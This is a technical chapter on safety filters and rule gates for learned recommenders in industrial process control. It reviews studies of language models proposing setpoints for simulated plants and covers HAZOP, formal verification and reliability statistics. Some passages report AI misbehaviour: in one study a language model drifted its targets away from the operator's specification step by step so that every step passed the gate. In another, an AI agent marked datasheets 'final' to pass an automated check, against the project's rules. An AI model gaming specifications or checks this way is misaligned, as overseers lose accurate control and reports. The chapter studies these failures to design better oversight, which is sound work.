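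### Training with the filter on or off

Engineers can train a recommender with the filter running or add the filter afterwards. If they add it afterwards, the recommender has not learned to account for the filter's changes to its recommendations. If the filter cuts only the inflow, for example, the chemical dose that the recommender chose for the original inflow will be wrong. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adds that a policy with no knowledge of its filter can behave too conservatively.

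Training with the filter on exposes the recommender to the effects of the corrections. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) gives this as a main advantage, along with faster learning, because the program no longer wastes trials on crashes. In a test with a drifting vehicle in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter made heavy corrections early in training and few by the end. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and operation, so that the program learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

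The benefit of a shield depends on the task. Alshiekh and colleagues found that learners controlling their hot-water tank reached the best policy in significantly less time with a shield. In a submarine video game, the shield prevented violations but did not change the learner's performance.

A recommender trained this way may come to depend on the filter, and how corrected requests are scored affects how strongly. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. In the first, a corrected request receives the score of the action that replaced it. On the large tank, requests for 4 and for 6 earn the same score at 4 m, because both produce an inflow of 4. The scoring therefore does not favor the safe request, and the recommender may keep requesting 6 permanently.

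The second option is to penalise requests that the shield corrects. This discourages unsafe requests, but the final policy may still make them, so the shield has to stay on after training under either option. Penalties can also make the policy worse. In one grid world, only a shielded learner that had no penalties and offered a ranked list of three actions at each step found the shortest route.

A recommender's dependence on the filter is hard to see in a plant's records. The recommender could output 6 in thousands of recommendations while the level stays safe. If a technician then switches the filter off for maintenance, the next recommendation of 6 takes the water past 5 m in two and a half minutes. A plant can prevent this with an interlock that disconnects the recommender whenever the filter is off. Loosening the filter also changes the recommender's effect on the plant, because recommendations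 that never took effect before may now reach the valve. Engineers therefore need to test the two together after changing either one.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, train with a barrier filter so that the policy learns the limits and can then run without the filter. Their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. This is good evidence that training can produce safe behavior. But in a process plant, a policy without a filter has no check on its actions in conditions that training did not cover.

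### Learned action correction

Much of the recent work on these designs concerns robots and vehicles. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Heydari Shahna, 2025) is somewhat closer to industrial plants. It combines a neural network for heavy mobile machines with a conventional robust controller, under two safety layers.

In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), Durkin, Stolte and colleagues from Imperial College London and Shell tested a different kind of safety layer on a simulated 1 m³ reactor that makes a polymer. The reaction gives off heat, and at about 365 kelvin (K), or 92 °C, it can run out of control. Every 30 minutes for 100 hours, a controller adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the substance that starts the reaction.

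For each of three tasks, they recorded 100 runs under conventional controllers with random tunings, then trained two policies on the records. One copied the recorded actions, and the other used offline reinforcement learning. A separate neural network learned to predict a cost, which was the distance from the target polymer concentration plus the distance from the target temperature. During operation, the safety layer moves each proposed action a in state s a short way in the direction that lowers the predicted cost ĉ:

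$$a_{\text{new}}=a-\eta\,\nabla_a\hat c(s,a)$$

The engineers choose the step size η. The network's structure makes the predicted cost convex in the action, so in any given state the cost has a single valley and a step downhill leads towards the bottom. With an ordinary network, the predicted cost can have many valleys, and a step downhill may lead to a poor one.

In the table below, 0 is the score of the worst recorded run and 100 that of the best:

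| Controller | Startup | Grade change down | Grade change up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
| Copying policy | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Copying policy with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Reinforcement learning policy | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Reinforcement learning policy with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.0 |

The correction greatly improved the copying policy, although it caused some overshoot early in the runs. It barely changed the better policy's average score. Durkin and colleagues report an average of 92.3 for the last row, but its three scores average 92.0, the same as without the correction. That policy benefited most clearly in its worst startup run, where its score rose from 72.7 to 81.1.

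The convex network explained only 73% of the variation in cost, against 99% for an ordinary network, but its corrections worked better, so choosing by accuracy alone would have been a mistake. Although trained on the same records, the two networks often recommended opposite changes to the coolant temperature.

Durkin and colleagues call their method a safety layer, and the simulated reactor stayed within safe bounds throughout the runs with the corrected copying policy. But the method lacks the features that make a written rule useful. It contains no limit that a reviewer could compare with the equipment's rating. It adjusts proposals but never refuses one, and retraining can change its behaviour. The correction is also trained on the same records as the policy, so both may be wrong about the same unfamiliar conditions.

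The cost does not measure danger. In one task the target is 355 K, so 345 K adds as much to the cost as 365 K, even though the lower temperature only slows the reaction and the higher one may start a runaway. Durkin and colleagues suggest that future costs could include violations of pressure or temperature limits. That would make the corrections more relevant to safety, but they would still depend on a learned estimate.

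A proof does not easily carry over to a learned filter either. *FAITH* (2026) proves a result for a perfect filter, but the filter it uses is a trained approximation, so the result does not guarantee how the running controller will behave. On the polymer reactor, engineers could use the learned correction to improve each proposal and then apply a written barrier rule that limits how fast the temperature may approach 365 K.

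## A language model behind a rule gate on a simulated distillation column

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026), an independent researcher, tested a language model as the learned recommender on a simulated distillation column. Rosenthal ran the model with and without a rule layer that simulates each proposal before accepting it, and recorded every rejection and the limit that caused it. None of the companies in the earlier cases has published such a record.

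### The column and the four set-ups

The column is Skogestad's "Column A", a standard test case in control research. Under normal conditions, it receives an equal mixture of two liquids. The top product should be 99% light liquid by mole, and the bottom product 1%. The controller can adjust two flows, the reflux (condensed liquid returned to the top of the column) and the boil-up (vapour rising from the bottom).

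The two purity targets are hard to control separately. More reflux makes the top product purer but also carries light liquid down into the bottom product. The bottom controller responds with more boil-up, which sends heavy liquid upwards and cancels most of the improvement at the top. Engineers measure this interaction with the relative gain, which is the effect of reflux on top purity when boil-up is fixed, divided by its effect when the bottom controller keeps bottom purity constant. It would be 1 without interaction but is about 36 here, so the bottom controller cancels about 97% of the effect of reflux on top purity.

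Rosenthal compared four set-ups on the same column, with the same feed changes and the same level controllers:

| Set-up | Purity targets | What adjusts the flows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Fixed at 0.99 and 0.01 | PID loops |
| Predictive control | Fixed at 0.99 and 0.01 | Linear MPC |
| Language model | Proposed by the model every five minutes | Linear MPC |
| Language model with gate | Proposed by the model, then tested by the gate | Linear MPC |

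The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights anyone can download. At each step, a program gave it the purities, flows, feed conditions and accumulated error, and the model returned two targets and a reason. Simple written checks then tested whether the targets were physically possible and whether the top target was higher than the bottom one. If a check failed, the model had up to two more attempts. These checks ran in both language-model set-ups, so even the "ungated" model had a small rule layer.

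Performance is measured by an error, which is how far the purities were from 0.99 and 0.01, added up over time. A purity that is off by 0.01 for an hour adds 0.6 to the error. Rosenthal calls these two values the specification, and the error is measured from them even if the model has proposed other targets.

### How the gate tests a proposal

The gate copies the column's complete state into a second simulation and runs it 30 minutes ahead, holding the proposed targets and the current feed constant while the predictive controller works as usual. It then checks the whole 30 minutes against nine constraints, which cover the two purities, the amounts of liquid in the condenser and reboiler, physically possible compositions and flows, and the range of the actuators. For example, the purity of the top product must stay between 0.97 and 0.99, and the bottom product may contain at most 0.03 light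 liquid.

If the simulated column breaks a constraint, the gate discards the proposal and sends the last target it accepted. It also records the constraint and the margin to each of the nine limits, so an engineer can replay any decision. The gate rejects a proposal if its simulation fails to finish. If the gate rejects the first proposal, the run ends because there is no earlier target to send.

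Unlike a predictive safety filter, this gate doesn't require its simulation to end in a state from which the column can be kept safe, so a proposal that leads to trouble after 31 minutes can pass. The gate also used a copy of the simulation it was protecting, which gave it a perfect model that no real plant could offer.

### Where the language model helped and where it did harm

Rosenthal tested 16 combinations of feed flow and feed composition that differed from normal conditions. In one kind of test, the column started with flows suited to normal operation and had to reach its targets under the unusual feed. In the other, it started on target and had to stay there after the feed changed.

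The ungated language model was better than predictive control at reaching the targets. Its 95th-percentile error, the level that only 5% of results exceed, was 58.6, against 162.1 for predictive control. The predictive controller relies on a linear approximation of the column, which becomes inaccurate far from the conditions it was fitted to. Rosenthal varied the controller's penalty on large moves by a factor of up to 1,000, and no single value worked well in both normal and unusual conditions. The language model could choose different targets as conditions in the column changed.

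This result is weaker than it looks. Rosenthal didn't test a nonlinear predictive controller, or one that switches between several linear models, although either would address the same weakness. An error of 58.6 is also very large. Even if it is a total over all five one-hour scenarios, the two purities were off by a combined 0.2 on average. About 416 of the model's 800 runs of this kind collapsed. The error figures appear to cover only completed runs, and if so, they understate the model's error.

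When the column only had to stay on target, the language model did about ten times worse, with a 95th-percentile error of 3.90 against 0.38. (The factor of 16 that Rosenthal gives first is the upper end of the confidence interval.) Under normal starting conditions, the errors were as follows, with medians for the language-model set-ups:

| Change in the feed | Basic control | Predictive control | Language model | Language model with gate | Language model over basic control |
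|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more flow | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | Similar to ungated | 1.020 |
| 20% less flow | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.061 | 0.549 |
| 10% more light liquid | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| 10% less light liquid | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.147 |

The last column of the table comes from a separate test of whether a plant could use a language model instead of buying and maintaining MPC. The language model ran directly above the PID loops. Every run finished, but the errors were about two to eight times those of the same loops with fixed setpoints, so fixed setpoints would have been the better choice for this distillation column.

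The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the harm that the language model itself did under normal conditions. After a 20% drop in flow, the gate replaced every proposal except the first with the specification, so the column was in effect running under predictive control with fixed targets. Its error should therefore have matched the 0.021 for predictive control, but it was 0.061, probably because the two controllers were tuned differently. The ungated model's error of 0.198 is about three times 0.061.

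Rosenthal repeated the 16-point comparison with a second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super. It was also worse than predictive control at staying on target, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 2. Only 33 of its 800 runs from unusual conditions finished, too few to confirm the first model's advantage in those conditions. Both tests support using predictive control when the column is already on target. How much worse a language model does in that case depends on the model and its instructions.

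### A drift that passed every check

The language model made its worst errors by gradually moving the target away from the specification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change in the feed raises the fraction of light liquid in the bottom product from 0.010 to 0.014. The model proposes 0.014 as the new target, so the predictive controller detects no error and stops correcting the purity. The fraction rises to 0.018, the model proposes 0.018, and so on. Without the gate, one simulated run was heading toward a bottom product that was 69% light liquid.

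This happened after a 20% rise in flow at two operating points where the flow was already high. The model followed the bottom purity in 6 of 10 runs at one point and followed the top purity down in 5 of 10 at the other.

The gate accepted the early steps because each was safe by itself. When it tested a target of 0.014, it simulated a column that stayed at about 0.014 for half an hour, well below the limit of 0.03. The danger came from the targets the model would propose later, but the simulation assumed the target would not change again. A longer simulation with a constant target would also have missed the danger.

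Rosenthal reports that the gate caught 100% of violations but explains that this result was guaranteed, because the gate's own simulation defines what counts as a violation. The figure leaves out the early steps of the drift, which were hazards the gate missed.

Once the drift had brought the column close to a limit, the gate began to reject proposals, and the benefit was large:

| Operating point | Measure | Without gate | With gate |
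|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in the bottom product | Median error | 6.40 | 0.49 |
| | 95th percentile | 11.46 | 0.77 |
| Drift in the top product | Median error | 2.41 | 0.51 |
| | 95th percentile | 9.48 | 0.60 |

The gate achieved this by rejecting only about a fifth of the proposals at each point. The result almost exactly matched that of an earlier, smaller evaluation, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

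But the gate did not return the column to its specification, because it substituted the last accepted target, which had also drifted by then. If the gate had accepted 0.029 before rejecting 0.033, it would keep sending 0.029, almost three times the specified amount of light liquid. In the runs that Rosenthal examined, the column never returned to within 0.001 of its specification during the hour.

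In 7 of the 48 rejections in the earlier evaluation, the gate blocked the model's proposal to return to the specification because the sudden change required a negative flow in the simulation. The gate kept the drifted target instead. This didn't happen in the repeat. A substitute that moved back towards the specification in small steps might avoid the problem, but Rosenthal didn't test one.

#### One more line in the prompt

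The original prompt told the model to minimise the error without saying that the error was measured from the operator's specification. This could mean either holding the specification or keeping the target close to the plant, and the model's stated reasons showed that in some runs it had taken the second meaning. Rosenthal added one instruction to remove the ambiguity and ran the ungated model again. The model then held the specification at every step, and drift fell from 6 of 10 runs to none at one operating point and from 5 of 10 to none at the other.

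At the operating point where the bottom product had drifted, the median error with the new prompt was 0.126, about a quarter of the error with the gate and the old prompt. Prevention worked better than containment here, but the prompt is a weaker safeguard because a model may not follow it, while the gate limits the damage even if the prompt fails. All ten runs at each point were numerically identical, so they amount to little more than one result per point, and Rosenthal did not test the new prompt on a second model.

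The corrected prompt might also have removed much of the tenfold penalty, because the drift produced many of the worst runs, and a 95th percentile depends on those runs. Rosenthal had committed in advance not to change the prompt for the main comparison, and reran only three operating points with the corrected prompt.

A written rule could have stopped the drift at its start, without any simulation. A rule that no target may differ from the specification by more than 0.003 would have rejected the proposal of 0.014. Such a rule would also limit the model in unusual conditions, where its advantage came from choosing other targets. A plant could avoid this by applying the rule only after the column has reached its specification.

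### When the specification lies on a limit

Rosenthal ran the gated model 200 times across four operating points. The gate tested 1,839 proposals and rejected 590 (32%). Only 47 of the rejections stopped the drift described above, and 534 occurred because the top product's specification, 0.99, was also the upper limit for its purity.

A controller cannot hold a purity at exactly 0.99. After most of the feed changes, the predictive controller let it settle 0.00004 to 0.0006 higher, but the gate allowed an excess of only 0.000001 for rounding errors. Once the column was above the limit, the simulation broke the constraint almost immediately, whatever the model proposed. Under normal starting conditions, the gate rejected 11 of the 12 proposals in every run for three of the four feed changes, 330 rejections in total.

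These cases posed little or no danger. Making a product purer than necessary usually uses extra steam, and an excess of 0.0006 is unlikely to harm anyone. But the gate's list of safety constraints included the limit, and the gate applied it exactly as written.

The consequences were worst at an operating point with low feed flow, where all 50 of Rosenthal's runs with the gated model stopped at the first step. Each time, the model correctly proposed the specification itself, but the simulated top purity went 0.0005 over the limit within six seconds, before any change in the feed. The gate had no earlier target to send, so the run ended. Without the gate, the model had never drifted at this point, so the gate made the best-behaved operating point unusable while still allowing runs at more troublesome ones.

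A real plant would switch to its fallback controller instead of stopping. Here, the fallback would presumably be predictive control at the fixed specification, which the gate had just rejected.

Rosenthal also sorted the same 590 rejections by their effect, which is a separate count:

| Effect of the rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced the proposal with a different target, usually the specification | 318 |
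| Replaced the specification with itself, so nothing changed | 221 |
| Ended the run because there was no earlier target | 51 |

At least 262 rejections must belong to both the 534 and the 318, because the two numbers add up to 262 more than 590. In those cases, the gate stopped a proposal because of the badly placed limit and happened to replace it with something different and often better. This explains why the gate reduced the error after a 20% drop in flow. The column did better with the language model shut out of the loop almost completely.

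One of the 51 runs that ended did so for a reason unrelated to the specification. With no change in the feed, the model first proposed 0.98 and 0.02, and the simulated bottom product went over 0.03. A recommender can fail the first test by itself, so a gate needs a safe target to send before the first proposal arrives.

Rosenthal had predicted in writing that the gate would intervene mostly after a 20% rise in flow and never under normal conditions. Both predictions were wrong, even though the same person had chosen the specification, the limits and the gate's rules. Sending the specification through the gate at each operating point, without the language model, would have exposed the conflict.

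The obvious remedy is a margin between the target and the limit, which Skogestad calls a backoff. A target of 0.989 would be 0.001 below the limit, a larger margin than the largest excess Rosenthal measured. If customers need 0.99, engineers could raise the limit instead, provided that it does not protect anything. Rosenthal considers a backoff the most important improvement and suggests making the test for the first proposal more tolerant next, but has not tried either.

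### Other tests of language models in process control

Earlier work also found language models weak at routine regulation. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used a language model to control two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. Other programs checked each proposal and, if it failed, prompted the model for another. The average temperature error was 1.03 with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with PID control. The gap was wider in a simulation of the heaters, where the errors were 0.62 and 0.21.

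The language models sometimes made basic physics mistakes, such as ignoring heat losses or giving both heaters equal power when one was already hotter. In one example, the predicted temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. Decisions on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average, and the temperatures kept changing in the meantime. These models are much older than today's, but the delay would still matter for any process that changes this fast.

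#### Abnormal situations

Language models have done much better at handling problems that ordinary control was not designed for. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026), of the chemical company SABIC, tested them on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a complete chemical plant. A program called the model when an alarm sounded and for regular checks. The model could change setpoints within limits, switch on two protective control functions, start one of four prepared procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. It could also try an action in a simulator first.

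There were 13 scenarios with three runs each. Basic control kept the plant within its hard limits in 24 of the 39 runs, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each did so in all 39. DeepSeek-V4-Flash performed poorly at routine regulation on Rosenthal's column, but the task here favours the model more. It mostly acted when there was a problem, it was given each measurement's distance from its limit, and it only had to keep the plant running, which leaves far more room for error than holding a purity to the third decimal place.

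The checks contributed almost nothing to this result. When Alhazmi removed them, Sonnet-5 still succeeded in all 39 runs, and with the checks in place, the forward simulation had never rejected one of its actions. This does not make the rule layer unnecessary, because the fixed menu of actions stayed in place and already excluded anything as direct as moving a valve. Even if the runs were independent, 39 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%, which is far too high for a safety function.

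A language model was not essential for keeping the plant running either. Conventional advanced control designed for this plant managed all 39 runs, and a short table of fixed responses to alarms matched the model's result. Switching on functions that engineers had already built could solve all five dangerous scenarios. The model's advantage was in finding the cause, which it named at some point in all 15 dangerous runs, while the table did so in 2. The model was also more cautious than the conventional controller. In the dangerous runs it used about 19% less of one raw material, which suggests the plant also produced less.

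Across four configurations of three models, 3 of 156 runs ended in an automatic shutdown. In two of those three runs, every action passed its check, but together the actions drove a vessel's level to its limit. In one of these two, the disturbance would have corrected itself if the model, GLM-5.2, had done nothing. Both are the same kind of failure as the drift on Rosenthal's column, though the plant and model differ.

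#### Choosing the check

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several ways of checking a language model's actions on a simulated plant with a reactor, a distillation column and 11 separate safety functions. When nobody intervened, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 fault combinations tested. Three of the four models tested reduced this to between 5 and 8 stops when their actions were checked.

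The type of check mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. Without a check, the plant stopped 13 times. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and operating procedures reduced this to 7. When a second call to the same model judged each action, the plant stopped 15 times. The second call may make the same mistakes as the first. Each combination ran only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 7 and 15 is a good reason to prefer written rules to checks by a weak model.

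Some of their checks simulate 30 minutes ahead, as Rosenthal's gate does. One compares each action with doing nothing and, if no action solves the problem, can still choose the one that helps most. Alhazmi's simulation makes a similar comparison. On Rosenthal's column, such a test would have avoided the 221 rejections that replaced a specification with an identical one, since the proposal was no worse than the alternative. It would not have prevented the drift, because it would have compared each new target with one that had already drifted.

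A check cannot help when none of the available actions works. For each of four fault combinations that included a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would have kept the plant running.

In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) give each control loop its own language model and let selectors settle conflicts between limits, without simulating the models' proposals. The selectors work the same way whatever the models propose, which protects the order of priorities. But a selector can only choose among the signals it receives, so a poor proposal can still pass if it doesn't conflict with a limit. They tested the idea on a four-day simulation of dairy barn ventilation, a much more forgiving process than a distillation column.

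## Testing a rule layer and keeping it valid

Engineers find a plant's rules by studying its hazards. They then check the rules against each other and try them on old records, simulated faults and live data. Rosenthal's gate shows why these checks are needed. It stopped every run at one operating point because a limit equalled the target, even though the same person had chosen both.

### Finding the rules

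In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team from several disciplines goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if each condition departed from its intended value. Standard guide words prompt the questions. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) notes that engineers have adapted the method from chemical processes to control systems, where the guide words can describe sensor readings and control signals. A recommender's output is one more signal, so a team can study it in the same way. For the heated water tank, part of the result might look like this:

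| Guide word | Deviation in the recommender's output | Rule it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | A setpoint of 90 °C | Reject anything above 75 °C |
| LESS | A setpoint of 50 °C | Reject anything below 60 °C |
| NO | No proposal for half an hour | Return to the old timetable |
| REVERSE | A lower setpoint when the next stage needs hotter water | Tie the minimum to that stage's demand |
| OTHER THAN | A setpoint meant for another tank | Check the tank's identifier |

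The team also has to choose which quantities to study. *Requirements For Improved PHA Methods*, a critique of process hazard analysis (PHA), lists the completeness of this choice as a weakness of HAZOP. If the team applies the guide words to temperature and flow but never to the number of pump starts per hour, it won't write the rule that stops a recommender from running the pump in rapid bursts.

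The consultancy Process Improvement Institute describes two teams that each missed 5% of the major accident scenarios the other had found. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed only about 1 scenario in 400, but teams tend to miss the same things. The consultancy has audited thousands of HAZOPs and found gaps in how more than 80% of them covered non-continuous operation, including start-up and shutdown. A learned recommender usually has little data on those periods too, so a plant has good reason to keep it switched off until a study covers them.

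A HAZOP team also tends to look for something that breaks or departs from its design. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that this view of safety misses new causes of accidents in complex systems. In the drift on Rosenthal's column, no equipment failed, and each target change was small enough to pass the rules.

AI can draft a HAZOP, but people still have to review it. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an AI agent drafted a HAZOP of an ammonia plant with 67 deviations, 72 scenarios and 46 proposed actions, which no HAZOP team has yet reviewed. In the same project, a reviewer found that equipment datasheets had been marked "final" to pass an automatic check, although the project's rules required them to stay drafts until someone had checked them. A rule layer that accepts a proposal because a field reads "approved" can be bypassed in the same way.

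### Checking the rules against each other

A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses one to check whether a set of requirements can all hold at once. If they can't, the solver returns a conflicting subset for engineers to repair.

Replacing the water tank's pump could create such a conflict. If the new pump needs a flow of at least 1.6 kilograms per second, heating that flow to the 60 °C minimum takes about 269 kW, but the heater's limit is 250 kW. Any two of these three rules can be satisfied together, but no setting satisfies all three. BCOOLER's engineers discovered conflicts like this when the program produced no recommendation. A solver could have found at least some of them earlier.

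Rules that permit an action in one plant condition may forbid every action in another. If the pump needs only 1.2 kilograms per second, the rules work with feed water at 20 °C, because the heater needs about 202 kW. With feed water at 5 °C in winter, the heater would need 277 kW and no setting would satisfy the rules. Engineers should therefore have the solver search for any plant condition that leaves no permitted action.

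The solver can also find rules that never apply. A rule that cuts the power when the heating element passes 400 °C gives no protection if the element's sensor reads only up to 300 °C. To find ambiguous wording, the same tool generates five formal versions of a requirement and looks for values on which they disagree. On the tank, "above 75 °C" and "75 °C or more" differ only at exactly 75 °C, but a recommender that pushes the temperature to its limit will propose that value constantly.

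*Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) applied similar checks to tables that link readings to shutdown actions and found no conflicts or unreachable rules. A result like this is more convincing if engineers first plant a contradiction and confirm that the check detects it.

#### When engineers can check every case

Some rules are simple enough to test on every possible input. If a rule depends only on the proposed temperature, and proposals come in steps of 0.1 °C between 0 and 150 °C, a test program can try all 1,501 values. Logic with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million combinations, which a computer can also test.

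Rules with timers or memory are harder to check because their output depends on earlier inputs. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives the example of a stairwell-light program that ships with a controller board. When someone presses the button, one rule turns the light setting on if it is off, and the next turns it off if it is on. The controller runs the rules in order, so the first turns the setting on and the second immediately turns it off. The button never works, although each rule looks right by itself.

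The tool lets the inputs take any value at every pass through the program. It proves that a property holds at the start and that another pass can't break it, which covers every possible sequence of inputs. The tool proved 127 of 241 benchmark programs safe and gave no wrong verdicts, but it could not prove properties that depend on a longer history. It accepted only 115 of 413 programs from public repositories because it rejects any program with features it can't translate exactly.

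Such a proof covers every proposal that any model could make, so it remains valid when engineers retrain the recommender. This is a strong reason to test the rule layer itself instead of relying on tests of the model. A gate that simulates the plant, like Rosenthal's, is much harder to check exhaustively because its decision depends on the column's full state.

A proof also depends on engineers stating the right property. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how the physics laboratory CERN checked a system that keeps people out of radiation areas at GSI, a German accelerator centre. The program had too many configurations to test them all. In CERN's projects of this kind, the most common problem was that the written requirements were incomplete, although the program already worked as the engineers intended. In one example,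 one requirement is to switch an output on when signal A is present, and another is to switch it off when signal B is present. Neither covers the case where both signals are present, so the result depends on which line the programmer wrote last.

A correct proof applies only to a description of the plant. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that formal methods can't rule out that the description differs from the real world. Checking all 1,501 temperatures proves that the layer rejects 75.1 °C, but not that 75 °C is safe for the equipment or that the sensor is accurate.

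### Replay, simulated faults and parallel running

In a replay, engineers run stored readings and settings through the rule layer. If operators used those settings without trouble, each rejection is a possible false block. Replay can also expose wrong units, missing readings and rules that have never applied. But the records contain few hazards, and as with Yokkaichi's replay, they can't show how the plant would have responded to a different setting.

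*ADMITBench* (2026) tests recorded advice from language models against written rules for a stirred reactor and a distillation column. A wrong rule or incomplete procedure can produce a misleading verdict, so the benchmark's documentation recommends that people review each rule and be able to trace its source and reason. It also states that a good result does not authorise a plant to deploy the system.

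A set of test cases may not include each condition in proportion to how often it occurs in the plant. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests reweighting the results. If half the cases come from start-ups, where the layer blocks 8% of proposals, and half from normal running, where it blocks 0.5%, the unweighted average block rate is 4.25%. If start-ups take up 2% of the year, the expected rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 8%, or 0.65%.

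Engineers can simulate faults to see how the layer behaves when equipment fails. They might freeze the tank's temperature reading at 70 °C, delay the data by ten minutes, or stop the recommender halfway through a two-part change. This tests the fallback controller and the handover as well as the rules, and it is the safest way to try events that would damage a real plant. But it covers only the faults someone has thought of, and an error in the simulator can make a weak rule look adequate.

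Parallel running connects the recommender and the rule layer to live data but not to the equipment. Yokogawa used it as one of the stages at Yokkaichi. It reveals late messages, faulty sensors and false blocks, but not problems that arise only when the recommendations take effect. For example, the drift on Rosenthal's column would never have started, because the column would have stayed under its existing controller instead of following the language model's targets.

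### A published procedure for advanced control

ISO 15746-3, *Automation systems and integration* (2020), sets out a procedure for verifying and validating advanced process control and optimisation systems. Its checkpoints fall in five phases: requirements analysis, design, development, execution and support. HAZOP and the solver checks fit most naturally into requirements analysis and design, and upkeep into support.

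Verification checks whether the output of a phase meets the conditions set at its start, while validation checks whether the system meets the needs of its intended users. The tank's old minimum of 60 °C protected a heat exchanger that the plant has since replaced. That minimum would pass verification if the program enforced it exactly, but it should fail validation because nobody needs it any more.

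ISO uses two forms of indicator at the checkpoints. Judgement indicators have a pass or fail result. Quantitative indicators come from a formula, and the standard's example is the mean squared error between the setpoint and the measurement:

$$\text{MSE}=\text{mean}\left[(SV-PV)^2\right]$$

SV is the setpoint and PV is the measured value. A smaller error between them means steadier control, but it isn't evidence of safety. If the setpoint is 75 °C and a faulty sensor reads 75 °C while the water is at 85 °C, the error is zero. A plant that uses the procedure for a rule layer also needs indicators for missed hazards and false blocks.

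### How much proof comes from running without failure

A plant owner might want to show that dangerous failures of the whole system occur less than once in 100 years. If they occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5% when λ is 0.01 per year:

$$T=\frac{\ln 20}{0.01}\approx 300 \text{ years}$$

To support the claimed limit on the rate of dangerous failures with 95% confidence, one plant would have to run for 300 years without such a failure, or 30 identical plants for ten years each. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means a record this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were higher than the limit.

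The result is about 2.6 million hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 that lists 3 million failure-free hours for the lowest integrity level at the same confidence. The software must not change during that time, the operating conditions must match those of future use, and any failure restarts the count. If engineers retrain the recommender every month, each plant can provide at most a month of evidence for the combined system, so they would need 3,600 identical plants to reach 2.6 million hours.

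Daniels and Tudor don't accept that running many plants for a short time is equivalent to running one plant for a long time. They give the example of a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for about 35,000 hours without failing and then fail on 29 February 2020. A thousand copies running for a month in summer would not reveal the fault. They conclude that such statistics give too optimistic a picture of most software.

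Littlewood and Strigini accept the statistics for modest claims but show that, for an observer with no other evidence, a year without failure gives only an even chance that the next year will be failure-free. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that failures and successes often depend on each other, and that even a small dependence can change the result considerably.

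Engineers can shorten the wait by testing the protection on individual demands. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). Showing this takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, which engineers can run in a simulated environment but could not possibly collect by waiting for real emergencies.

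They can also test the parts separately. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes how to combine failure-free tests of components into a cautious limit for the whole system. If a recommender makes one hazardous proposal a year, and the rule layer and the alarm response each fail at most 1 time in 10, a dangerous failure occurs at most once in 100 years. Showing this limit for each part with 95% confidence takes 29 trials without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The confidence that both parts meet their limits is then at least 90%. These 58 trials can replace 300 years of running only if the two parts fail independently and the estimate of one hazardous proposal a year is right.

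### Why most blocks may be false

A recommender that makes a proposal every five minutes makes 105,120 a year (12 × 24 × 365). In this hypothetical example, 0.1% of the proposals are hazardous, and the rule layer catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones.

| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 104 | 1,050 | 1,154 |
| Accepted | 1 | 103,965 | 103,966 |
| Total | 105 | 105,015 | 105,120 |

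The layer blocks about three proposals a day, and only 9% of the blocks are justified. Operators who investigate ten blocks in a row may well find nothing dangerous and start asking for looser rules. Yet the layer stops 104 hazards a year. It misses one a year, so the remaining protection has to work at least 99 times in 100 to keep dangerous failures below one a century.

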